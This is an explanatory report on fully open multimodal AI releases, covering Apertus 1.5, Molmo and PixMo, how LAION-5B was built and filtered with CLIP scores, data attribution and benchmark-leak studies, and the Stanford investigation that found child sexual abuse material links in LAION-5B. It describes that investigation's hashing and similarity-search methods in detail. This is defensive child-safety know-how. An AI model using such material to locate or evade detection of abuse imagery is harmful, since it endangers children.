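# Releasing the weights and training data of multimodal AI models: benefits, risks and governance

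## What a fully open multimodal release contains

A multimodal AI model takes in or produces images, audio or video as well as text. Developers train one with a program that works through a very large collection of examples, called the corpus, and adjusts billions of numbers, called the weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. The weights are the finished model, so anyone with a copy of them and a powerful enough computer can run the model and change it.

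The companies behind the most capable models release neither the weights nor the training data. Many other developers release only the weights. A few projects, most of them at universities and non-profit institutes, also release the training data and training code, so outsiders can check what the model was trained on. Publishing image data raises problems because the images show real people, most are under copyright, some may be illegal to possess, and publishers cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

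### Models that read pictures and models that make them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, if it is given a photograph of a street and asked how many bicycles are in it, the model writes a number. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes how such models are usually built. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A connector converts those lists into the form a language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes the picture and question as one sequence and writes the answer piece by piece. The paper's model, Molmo, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Its successor, Molmo 2, also accepts video.

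Apertus 1.5, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. It accepts text, images and audio but produces only text. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate program first replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 codes. Each second of sound becomes 40 codes. The language model then handles these codes much as it would the words of an unfamiliar language. The team built Apertus 1.5 by further training the text-only Apertus 1.0 of September 2025, using about 4 trillion tokens (word fragments and codes) for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger.

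An image generator works in the opposite direction, producing a picture from a text description. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open example, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using the description to guide each step. Both kinds of model learn from pictures paired with words, so one corpus can serve both. LAION-5B, the web corpus that the Stable Diffusion project drew on, has also helped train models that caption pictures and answer questions about them.

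### The parts of a release

A complete release has five parts, and each permits something that the others do not.

| Part | What it is | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Run the model on private hardware, adapt it with new data, pass it on |
| Training data | The examples, or a list of where to find them | Search for a particular picture, person or work; remove material and train again |
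| Code | The programs that cleaned the data and trained and tested the model | See exactly what each filter did, and rerun it |
| Recipe | The order of training stages, the proportions of each dataset, the settings | Repeat the training, or change one choice and compare |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights from earlier points in training | Trace when the model picked up an ability or a fact |

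The owner of a closed model releases neither the weights nor the training data, and users send requests to the owner's servers. An open-weight release includes the weights but not the training data. The Open Source Initiative, in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), grants that this is already valuable, because users can run the model locally for the price of hardware and electricity and adapt it without handing private data to anyone. But they cannot find out why the model gives a certain answer, because the answer may depend on training data that nobody outside has seen. The initiative contrasts this with Olmo, Ai2's text model, which comes with its full corpus and checkpoints. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

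The Apertus 1.5 release has all five parts. Xu and colleagues published the two final models, major intermediate checkpoints, and the weights after each later stage of training. They also published the training code, the data-preparation programs, the test suites, and a list of the training datasets with their versions and licences.

Other releases are harder to classify, since a multimodal model usually contains parts that somebody else trained. Ai2's *Molmo 2* announcement, from December 2025, presents three variants. The variants with 4 and 8 billion weights are built on Qwen 3, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The variant with 7 billion uses Olmo, and is the only one Ai2 calls "fully open". The original Molmo is also hard to classify because its image encoder was mostly CLIP, which OpenAI released without its training data. Deitke and colleagues promised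 a further version with a fully open encoder and language model. So a developer can publish every example it collected and still release a model that includes a part trained on undisclosed data. Parts of a release can also arrive late. The full Molmo 2 codebase came out almost three months after the weights.

Complete releases are still rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

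### The dispute over the word "open"

The definition of open-source AI matters because laws and buyers increasingly give such systems special treatment. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a version for AI in October 2024. It is based on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To secure these freedoms, a developer must release the weights, the code and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover all the data, including data the developer cannot share, and explain where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all data that is publicly available or obtainable from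 third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

That text does not require the developer to release the data itself. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of answers to common questions from the Open Source Initiative, is stricter. It sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that anyone may legally copy and pass on. They must say where to find data that is visible on the public web, or that others can obtain or buy. A detailed description is enough only for data that they cannot share, such as medical records.

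Apertus sets a stricter standard than the initiative's definition. Xu and colleagues count five axes of openness: weights, data, code, recipes and values. The data axis requires more than a description, and the team trained only on datasets that anyone can download. The values axis refers to the Apertus charter, a published statement of the principles meant to guide the model's behaviour. The initiative's definition has no counterpart to this axis and deliberately leaves responsible development to other rules. On access, though, Apertus is arguably less open than the definition requires. Its weights carry Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading them. That is hard to reconcile with the definition's freedom to use the system for any purpose without asking permission.

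The Open Source Initiative accepts a description of training data in place of the data itself, mostly for legal reasons. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that EU copyright law lets developers mine works for training but gives them no right to redistribute those works. Patients may agree to the use of their scans in a medical model but not to publication. Copyright also differs from country to country (Italy claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*), so a dataset that is free to share in one place may not be in another. The initiative argues that requiring developers to publish everything would limit open-source AI to the small set of models that can be trained on freely shareable data. The volunteers who helped to draft its definition of open-source AI also judged that someone who wants to modify a model needs the training and data-processing code more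 than the data.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, thinks the Open Source AI Definition defeats its own purpose by not requiring the release of training data. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) objects that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training set. He says the Open Source Initiative refused to publish a definition that no existing system could meet, so it fitted the definition to what companies were already doing. He also questions the absence of painters, novelists and musicians while programmers decided what could be done with their work. Kühn is less certain about the remedy. He considers freely licensed public training sets the ideal but allows that some compromise may prove acceptable, and he wanted the document published as recommendations until people understood the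 matter better. A year later, FOSS Force (2025) listed the missing data requirement among the main complaints and found that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, were still unpersuaded.

Much of the disagreement is about what the data is for. Someone adapting a model will normally start from the weights and add new examples, so a good description of the original data may be enough. But no one can search a description to find out whether a particular photograph is in the corpus. The volunteers answered a question about modifying a model, and they might not have given the same answer about inspecting its data.

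Apertus 1.5 also offers some evidence of how much the restriction to open data limits fully open models. Xu and colleagues found it competitive with other fully open models on images and audio, and strongest on documents and long recordings. Specialised models remained better at visual perception and at transcribing English. The restriction has therefore not prevented a useful model, but the comparison cannot show how far open data reduced performance, because the systems also differ in other ways.

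The Open Source Initiative is still discussing the future of its definition of open source AI. It announced in November, in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), that it had held the first of a series of meetings on the subject.

### From web page to corpus

The largest public image datasets contain links to images rather than the images themselves. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released LAION-5B in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs of image links and captions. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs that it never published, and LAION wanted outsiders to have something comparable. The papers on LAION-5B describe its construction in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

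LAION started with data from Common Crawl, another non-profit, which has copied large parts of the public web since 2008. Each of Common Crawl's recent snapshots covers around 3 billion pages. LAION used the metadata files, which list the links and image tags on each page, rather than the pages themselves. It picked out every image that had "alt-text", the short description that a web author writes for screen readers or for cases where the picture fails to load. This gave LAION an address and a caption for each image without any human labelling. Alt-text is often poor, and *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that it may be advertising for search engines or an incoherent string of keywords.

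A language detector then sorted the captions. In the finished corpus, 2.32 billion are in English, 2.26 billion are in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion are too short or odd for the detector to identify a language. Many in this last group are names of products and places. Around 300 cheap rented machines fetched the pictures, each processing 10,000 addresses in 10 to 15 minutes. The team discarded captions of fewer than five characters, image files under 5 kilobytes, duplicates, and pictures so large that they might have been intended to crash the software.

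What remained was some 50 billion candidates, many with captions that had little to do with the picture. To sort them LAION used CLIP itself. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and OpenAI trained the two together so that a picture and its own caption come out as similar lists of numbers. The measure of likeness is the cosine similarity. For an image list u and a caption list v,

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

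The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two lists.

Real CLIP lists have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and the caption "dog in the snow" gives (4, −3, 0), which has length 5. The products sum to 8 − 3 + 0 = 5, so the similarity is 5 / (3 × 5), or about 0.33. A second page shows the same photograph with the caption "free shipping", which gives (3, −4, 0), also of length 5. The products sum to 6 − 4 + 0 = 2, so the similarity is 2 / (3 × 5), or about 0.13.

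LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26, so it would keep the first caption and drop the second. This filter removed about 90 per cent of the candidates and left just under 6 billion. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the announcement of the release, explains that the team chose these cut-offs by looking at results. *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021) reports a stricter cut-off of 0.3 for the earlier LAION-400M, though 0.28 and 0.29 had also seemed acceptable in many cases.

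A cut-off of 0.28 is stricter than it looks on a scale that ends at 1, because CLIP scores cluster at the low end. Knowing Machines, a research project that examined LAION-5B, found only 22,645 images in it with a score above 0.5. It also found that the highest scores tend to go to pictures with the caption printed inside them, which reflects how CLIP scores images more than how good the captions are. Schuhmann and colleagues accept that their corpus inherits CLIP's flaws and biases. Using CLIP as the filter is also an odd choice for a transparency project, because CLIP's own training set is secret.

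LAION filtered for harmful content in a separate, lighter step. It tried to remove illegal material with the same CLIP lists, but left in most pornographic and other offensive pictures. It gave each a score for how likely it was to be unsafe, so that users could set their own limit. The classifier flagged about 3 per cent. Some illegal material remained, and LAION (2023) withdrew the corpus after a Stanford researcher found links to child abuse images. LAION released a cleaned successor, Re-LAION-5B, in 2024.

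LAION then published a table with one row for each image-caption pair. Each row lists the image's address, width and height, the caption, the similarity between image and caption, and scores for unsafe content and watermarks. LAION also released a public tool for searching the dataset by phrase. A Creative Commons licence covers the table, but Beaumont notes that the images remain under their own copyright.

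### Who ends up with the pictures

A corpus of this kind is a URL index, a list of web addresses and captions without the images. LAION's *Questions, answered* page states that the organisation downloaded the images to compute the scores and then discarded them. The images remain on their original websites, so anyone who wants to train a model must download their own copy, which may contain billions of images. LAION supplied a tool that can download 100 million images in 20 hours on one ordinary machine, and ten machines could collect the whole corpus in about a week.

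In the initiative's four classes, an index like this is public training data, which others can inspect as long as it stays online. Two people who download the images from the same index a year apart get different corpora, because pages disappear and the owner of an address can replace the picture there. Downloading can also cause network problems. When the Apertus team collected images from such lists, its traffic resembled that of a web crawler and reached some sites on security blocklists. Xu and colleagues report that repeated attempts put the supercomputer's shared internet address at risk of being blocked, which would have disrupted unrelated research on the same machine.

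The alternative is a hosted corpus, where the publisher distributes the files themselves. Every user then receives identical pictures, but the publisher needs the right to store and distribute copies. For LAION-400M, its first release, LAION had both versions: a 50-gigabyte table of addresses and captions, and a 10-terabyte set with the pictures shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. It published the table and kept the pictures for internal use, and Schuhmann gives licensing as the reason. Hosting is easier where the publisher made the images or their licence allows copying. Size is another obstacle. MINT-1T, a mixed collection of images and text that the Apertus team used, takes up about 700 terabytes in raw form.

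Ai2 took a third approach with PixMo, the training data for Molmo. The value of such a corpus lies in its annotations, the descriptions and labels that people or programs write for pictures from elsewhere. Deitke and colleagues wanted long, exact captions that did not come from another company's vision-language model, since a model trained on those would largely copy that model. Paid annotators who type tend to mention only a few obvious things, and they can paste in a chatbot's answer. So the team had each annotator describe a picture aloud for at least 60 seconds, later 90. Software transcribed the speech, and a text-only language model tidied it into a caption. The recording also served as proof that a person had described the picture. The resulting captions cover 712,000 images and average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, a standard older dataset.

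PixMo has six more datasets. For one, annotators wrote questions about images and corrected answers drafted by a text-only model, which worked from a caption and any text in the image. This produced 162,000 question-answer pairs. For another, annotators named something in an image and clicked on every instance of it. Molmo learned to count by pointing from 2.3 million of these sets of points. Programs generated the other four datasets with little or no human labelling. These include 826,000 images of clock faces and 255,000 charts, tables and documents drawn by code.

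Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molmo2*, carried the method over to video and to groups of images with nine new datasets. People annotated five of them:

- captions for 104,000 videos, spoken first and then merged with frame-by-frame descriptions from the original Molmo, at an average of 924 words each
- 140,000 questions and answers about videos
- more than 650,000 requests to point at an object or event in a video
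- 15,000 descriptions of objects to follow through a clip, which annotators wrote on top of existing tracking data
- 72,000 questions and answers about small groups of related images

Software generated the remaining four: a million questions from automatic video captions, 300,000 more that also draw on the spoken words, 470,000 pointing and counting examples across several images, and 188,000 questions about sets of charts, tables and documents.

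Clark and colleagues write that they built all this without distilling from proprietary models, meaning without training on such a model's output. This needs qualifying, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, drafted the first answer to each video question from a written caption. The annotator then accepted the draft or revised it in conversation with the model. Questions about groups of images were answered the same way. Some sentences in the published answers are therefore probably Claude's wording. However, no closed vision-language model described the pictures or videos, and what the answers report about the videos came from Ai2's captioner and the annotators.

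An annotated dataset can combine the publisher's own work with other people's media. Ai2 made the captions, questions and points, and can publish them as its own work. It also generated the clocks and charts, so no outside photographer has a claim on them. But the photographs in PixMo came from the open web, and many of the Molmo 2 videos came from YouTube or other researchers' datasets. A publisher of such material has the same choice as LAION. It can host copies and take responsibility for them, or list their locations and leave each user to download and store their own copies.

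## What outsiders can do with published training data

An outsider with a copy of the corpus can search it, compare it with other collections, change it and train on it again. Researchers have used these methods to find out where a model's answers come from, whether its test scores are reliable and how it learns. The most detailed studies are of text models, and multimodal studies cover only some of these uses.

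### Tracing an output to its source

Ai2 runs a public tool that takes an answer from one of its Olmo text models and finds the passages that also occur word for word in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in a few seconds. It uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Even if the exact phrase is missing, the closest matches are next to where it would be, so one lookup from each starting point in the answer finds the longest match. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual passages, fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by relevance.

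When Olmo linked Seattle's Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair, users could open the web pages in its training data that contained the same words and judge whether to trust them. In Olmo's solution to a competition mathematics problem, one line of the calculation matched the training data verbatim.

A match does not show that a document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. Exact matching also fails when someone has lightly edited the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code after its variables were renamed. Each new name broke the match, so on passages longer than 15 tokens the tool ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did.

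Word-for-word search has no direct counterpart for pictures, since a generated image can draw on thousands of training images without copying any of them. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, instead call a training image influential if the model could no longer produce the output without it. Testing that directly would mean retraining the model without each candidate image, which is far too expensive. They therefore start from the other end. They adjust the model until it "unlearns" the generated picture, then measure how much worse it has become at reconstructing each training image x:

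influence(x) = error on x after unlearning − error on x before

The images with the largest increase are probably the ones that the picture depended on. Ranking the images this way takes two hours per picture for a corpus of only 100,000 images, so the team trained a second model that predicts the ranking in seconds. The second model works on Stable Diffusion with LAION's data.

Wang and colleagues fully tested the method only on a small image generator. They removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images ranked as most influential, retrained the generator from scratch and measured how much of its ability to reproduce the picture it had lost. Repeating this for Stable Diffusion would have taken too much computation. For that model, they could show only that the fast method predicts the slow method's ranking, not that removing the top-ranked images would have the expected effect.

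The evidence is more limited for vision-language models. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced answers from Qwen and Gemma models to individual training examples, and to the phrase and the part of the image that carried the influence. The weights of these models are open but their corpora are undisclosed, so the team could trace answers only to the task datasets it used itself, such as chest X-rays and questions about photographs. Removing the image from a query could almost reverse the ranking of influential examples, with a rank correlation as low as −0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. A tracing tool that uses only text could therefore identify the wrong examples.

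Outsiders can also count how often a subject appears in a corpus. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) asked how many pictures of a person or art style an image generator needs before it can imitate them. They took 400 names from each of four groups: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles. They searched LAION's captions for each name and used recognition software to discard pictures that did not show the person or style, since on average only 60 per cent did. They then had Stable Diffusion generate 1,000 images per name and scored how closely these resembled the training images. The resemblance jumped once a name had between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the group and model version.

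The estimate assumes that one face is about as easy to learn as another and that every picture of a face is equally useful for training. An experiment that avoided these assumptions would train a series of models on different numbers of images, which Verma and colleagues estimate would cost around $10 million for a single person or style. Outside auditors also used their access to LAION's data to find illegal images and personal information in it.

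### Checking whether test questions leaked

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. If the questions were in the training data, a model can score well by recalling the answers. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites the report on Meta's Llama 2, which found that more than 16 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used text benchmark, were contaminated in this way. Outsiders could not repeat Meta's check because they did not have the training data.

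Outsiders can also use public image datasets to check whether images from multimodal benchmarks appear in training data. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) compared three benchmarks with three public training sets, the largest a 100-million-image portion of LAION's data. It counted a benchmark image as leaked if its CLIP similarity to any training image was above 0.9. In the worst case, 84 per cent of a benchmark's images counted as leaked.

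That figure probably overstates the problem, because the measure also counts lookalikes and because training on a photograph does not reveal the answer to a question about it. The highest rate for images together with their questions and answers was 33 per cent, still enough to distort a ranking of models. The search covered only a small part of the data that large models train on. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) compared three benchmarks with the training data of seven multimodal models, and notes that leaks may go unnoticed where developers have not disclosed all their data.

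The Apertus team searched its own data for benchmark questions and removed 2,153 spoken conversations that overlapped with them. Because the datasets and code are public, anyone can rerun the search to check the result.

### Watching a model learn and forget

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the Olmo experiment that the Open Source Initiative cites. The researchers wanted to see what happens inside a model each time a fact appears in its training data. They needed facts that the model could not already have learned, so they had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each passage came with 15 unfinished sentences, 1,800 in all. A third of the sentences repeated the passage's wording exactly, a third paraphrased it, and a third required the model to combine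 several statements from the passage.

The team took copies of Olmo saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training. It restored the training program to its state at each point and continued training on Olmo's original data, replacing small parts of some batches with the invented passages. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in the same words or reworded each time. After every step, the team measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of each sentence.

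The probability jumped after each encounter and then sank again. To measure the forgetting, the team calculated the share of the gain that was left after t further steps:

retained(t) = (score after t steps − score before the first encounter) / (peak score − score before the first encounter)

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so they are negative. If a fact's score starts at −8, peaks at −4 and later falls to −7, the model has kept (−7 + 8) / (−4 + 8), or a quarter of the gain. The model forgot quickly at first and then more slowly, losing about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

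Exact repetition produced larger gains than rewording, but those gains also faded faster. At the earliest checkpoint the forgetting rate for exact recall was 0.26 with repeated passages and 0.20 with reworded ones. By 2,000 steps the model had retained about the same amount of knowledge with either method. Olmo with 7 billion weights learned more from each encounter than Olmo with 1 billion, but a model late in its training learned no more per encounter than one early on. Chang and colleagues suggest that a fact must therefore recur before the gain from the last encounter has faded, which would explain why models are poor at obscure facts however long they train. The results also help explain why removing duplicates from a corpus improves a model.

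One research team writes that it chose Olmo because Ai2 had published the intermediate checkpoints, the internal state of the training program and the order of the training data.

This evidence is all from text. A similar experiment with pictures could start from Apertus 1.5, but Xu and colleagues kept the full training state only at the boundaries between training phases. A checkpoint of the larger model takes up about 1.2 terabytes with the full training state, compared with 132 gigabytes for the weights alone. Outsiders can already compare the released checkpoints before and after each later stage of training. Xu and colleagues did this and found that preference alignment, a late stage that trains the model towards answers a judge prefers, had damaged one visual skill. When asked to draw a box around an object, the model still found the object but drew the box too loosely, and its scores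 fell by about 17 points.

### A fault that the data did not explain

Apertus 1.5 sometimes tells users that another company made it, mostly in less widely used languages. Apertus 1.0 did not do this. Xu and colleagues had all the data, so they could look for the cause. They had already dropped 4,306 conversations about the assistant's identity from one speech dataset as a precaution. They searched the rest of the post-training data and found no statement that said the model was another provider's.

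The team could only suggest explanations. Web pages in the pretraining corpus contain text written by other companies' chatbots, and some of the worked examples used in post-training also came from other models. The team cites recent research showing that a model can pick up another model's identity from its outputs even after researchers remove every mention of that identity. If that happened here, searching for company names would not find the responsible examples. Because the data is open, the team could test the idea by removing the suspect data and training again, though this would be expensive. An outsider with only the weights would not know which datasets to suspect.

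### Reproducing a model and adapting it

A full reproduction would run the published recipe on the published data and compare the result with the released model. Chang and colleagues resumed Olmo's training but did not repeat it from the start. For image models, the best-known case is CLIP, which LAION's researchers replicated on their own public data. The replication showed that the method works on other data, but it could not confirm what data OpenAI had used to train its model.

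According to the logs that Xu and colleagues published, the main training of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model took about 225,000 GPU-hours (256 supercomputer nodes for about 220 hours), and the larger model took 1.5 million. These figures cover only the step from Apertus 1.0 to 1.5, and training Apertus 1.0 from scratch used more than four times as much energy. A second team with the money to repeat this training might still not get the same corpus, because some of the image datasets contain only the images' URLs.

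Adapting a model is much cheaper, and it is how open projects have most clearly helped people whom companies neglect. The Apertus team further trained its smaller model to translate into Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland. Bilingual raters, who did not know which model had produced each translation, scored its output in one Romansh variety at 77 out of 100. Apertus 1.0 had scored 52, EuroLLM 4 and Ministral 0. The gain did not extend to Bernese German, where the score stayed at about 35.

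Speech recognition shows a similar pattern. On a test of Polish recordings, the smaller Apertus model got 44 per cent of words wrong, which is poor, but three specialised open-weight audio models got 65 to 99 per cent wrong. Those three models did far better than Apertus in English. Specialist fields can benefit too. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, Apertus scored 77, compared with 71 for the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL.

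Developers could do much of this with the weights alone, but the original data shows them which languages and subjects the model has already seen. They can also mix some of that data into further training, which helps because models tend to lose old skills while learning new ones. One group that Xu and colleagues cite had to keep at least 70 per cent text in its training data to stop a language model from losing its language ability while it learned to read images.

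### What publication costs the developer

A developer that publishes its corpus also gives it to competitors. Stability AI built a commercial image generator on data that LAION had collected for free, and any rival can download the video descriptions that Ai2 paid people to record. A university or non-profit institute has less to lose from this than a company that sells access to its model.

Publication also makes it easier to sue the developer. Getty Images found millions of its photographs in LAION's data, and a group of artists has sued Stability AI over imitations of their styles. Verma and colleagues offer their threshold as evidence for such cases. It could help either side, since a claim of imitation is weaker if the corpus holds only a few dozen of an artist's pictures. But a company with a secret corpus doesn't have to reveal how many it holds until a court orders disclosure.

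Storage is a smaller obstacle. Publishing a corpus adds only the cost of hosting the files, which developers can avoid by releasing an index of URLs instead. The Apertus team ran out of allocated storage while preparing its multimodal data and had to delete older files and ask for more space, but this would have happened even if the corpus had been kept secret.

The most serious cost may be a weaker model. In October 2026 Xu and colleagues compared Apertus 1.5 and Molmo2-8B, which they class as fully open, with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. All three have about 8 billion weights. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

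| Test | Apertus 1.5 8B | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 84.8 | 69.1 | 95.7 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 53.0 | 53.6 | 83.6 |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 61.0 | 63.9 | 79.6 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 39.8 | 52.6 | 53.9 |
| GQA (everyday photographs) | 59.2 | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 74.3 | 84.5 | 83.7 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 84.7 | 94.2 | 92.9 |

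Qwen3-VL-8B is well ahead on documents, infographics and mathematics. The three models are close on photographs, and Molmo2-8B scores slightly higher on diagrams and school science. The gap therefore varies by task, and several things other than open data could explain it.

Molmo2-8B is only partly open, because Clark and colleagues built it on Qwen 3, whose training data is secret. Molmo2-8B and Apertus also process images differently. Apertus converts each image into codes with a program trained only to reproduce pixels, and the team chose a version that uses a quarter as many codes as its predecessor. In the team's own tests, this compression lost the most detail on charts, medical images and documents. That loss would lower a DocVQA score regardless of the model's training data.

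The amount of training also matters. The larger Apertus model scored 82.6 on DocVQA, below the smaller one, which its developers attribute to a training run that ended before it had used all the multimodal data. The scoring method can distort results too. EuroVLM, another model in the comparison, scored 15.8 on AI2D because it answered in sentences where a letter was required, but the same answers scored 64.3 under more lenient scoring. A similar problem may have lowered Molmo2-8B's score, since Deitke and colleagues had reported about 92 on DocVQA for the original Molmo in their own tests.

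To isolate the effect of open data, someone would have to train the same model twice with the same amount of computing, once on publishable data only and once with restricted data added.

### Who has the computing power

For reproducing a model, a corpus of billions of images is useful mainly to the few institutions that can train on it. Even Wang and colleagues, a group from universities and Adobe, could not afford to retrain Stable Diffusion to check their results.

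Searching training data takes far less computing power than training a model. Liu and colleagues run OLMoTrace on a single rented machine with 256 gigabytes of memory, 40 terabytes of disk and no graphics processors. OLMoTrace took an average of 4.5 seconds to trace an answer of about 450 tokens. Its users need only a web browser, because Ai2 has already built the index. Verma and colleagues likewise used an existing model and an existing search tool for LAION's captions, and did not train an image generator.

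Searching images is harder when only their URLs are published, since somebody must first download the images and compute a list of numbers to represent each one. But one group can do that work and share the resulting search index with everyone else. Limited computing power is therefore a much stronger objection to publishing data for retraining than for search. A developer worried about the risks of a public release could instead give supervised access to the few groups able to retrain a large model.

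## Child abuse images and other harmful content in open corpora

In December 2023 a researcher at Stanford University found that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing or distributing such images is a crime in most countries. Earlier audits had found pornography and racist captions in LAION's data. Researchers could look for this content because LAION had published its links and captions, but everyone else who downloaded the corpus received the same links.

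### LAION's first filters

LAION's staff had discussed the risk of CSAM since at least 2021. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), lead engineer Richard Vencu wrote in LAION's public chat that the team had tried to remove links to it but could not guarantee that all were gone.

Schuhmann describes a two-stage filter for LAION-400M. First, software compared each picture's CLIP embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, with the embeddings of category words such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn". It tagged a picture NSFW ("not safe for work") if the two closest words were both sexual, UNSURE if one was, and UNLIKELY if neither was. It then removed pictures tagged NSFW or UNSURE if the caption or CLIP embedding suggested that they involved children.

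The second stage could catch only what the first had tagged. When LAION's team checked 3,456 pictures by hand, it found 12 that were NSFW. The tagging had missed eight of these and wrongly flagged 73 harmless pictures. Twelve pictures are too few to give a reliable miss rate, but the result was a poor sign for a filter meant to catch illegal material. Schuhmann did not consider it a problem, because less than 1 per cent of the data was NSFW.

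Schuhmann and colleagues warned that harmful images were likely to pass the filters for LAION-5B and advised against using the corpus outside academic research.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from known abuse images. A program can compute the hash of a new picture and check whether the hash is in the database, so nobody has to view the picture.

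An exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA, depends on every byte of a file, so identical files have the same hash, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. Exact matches are therefore almost never wrong, but they miss any copy that has been resized or saved again at lower quality.

A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks. In one simple version, a program shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each darker one. A resized copy gives nearly the same 64 digits. The program counts the positions where two hashes differ and reports a match if the count is below a cut-off, such as 5. A higher cut-off finds more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which the Stanford researcher used, is a more elaborate perceptual hash.

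Both kinds of hash detect only known images, because somebody must already have identified a picture as abuse and added its hash to the database. To find new images, investigators need a classifier that estimates what a picture shows, and someone with legal permission to check the result.

### How Stanford found the links

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel combined hash matching with classifiers and a search for similar pictures. Thiel was then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied harmful uses of technology. Hendrix interviewed him about the method in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

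The work began with a tip from another AI researcher, Alex Champandard, who had seen a Spanish caption in LAION-5B that appeared to describe child exploitation. Thiel's first sample produced no matches. In September 2023 he began a more systematic search, starting with links that had suspicious captions or that LAION's classifier had rated as most likely to be unsafe. He sent the addresses to PhotoDNA's online service, which fetched each picture and compared its hash with those of known abuse images. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff could legally view the pictures and who removed false matches.

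Thiel next used the confirmed images to find others. LAION had published a CLIP list for each picture, so he could search for the pictures whose lists were closest to a confirmed image's list. In one segment of the corpus, searches starting from 27 PhotoDNA matches returned 2,773 results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. This step could find pictures that LAION's classifier had rated as fairly safe. Thiel ran the new candidates through PhotoDNA as well.

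Two further checks looked for images that PhotoDNA might miss. Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, supplied a classifier designed to recognise abuse images that are not yet in any database, and C3P reviewed the pictures with the highest scores. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM in the United States, gave Thiel access to its exact hashes, which he compared with those already in the dataset's metadata. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that its researchers did not view any abuse images.

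Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 remained unconfirmed but were not necessarily false alarms.

Thiel regards the total as an undercount. About 30 per cent of the links he checked were already dead, although the pictures may have been online when developers downloaded them for training. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate, the original number would have been about 1.4 times (1 / 0.7) what he found. He told Hendrix that the true figure might be two to five times his count, but called this a gut feeling.

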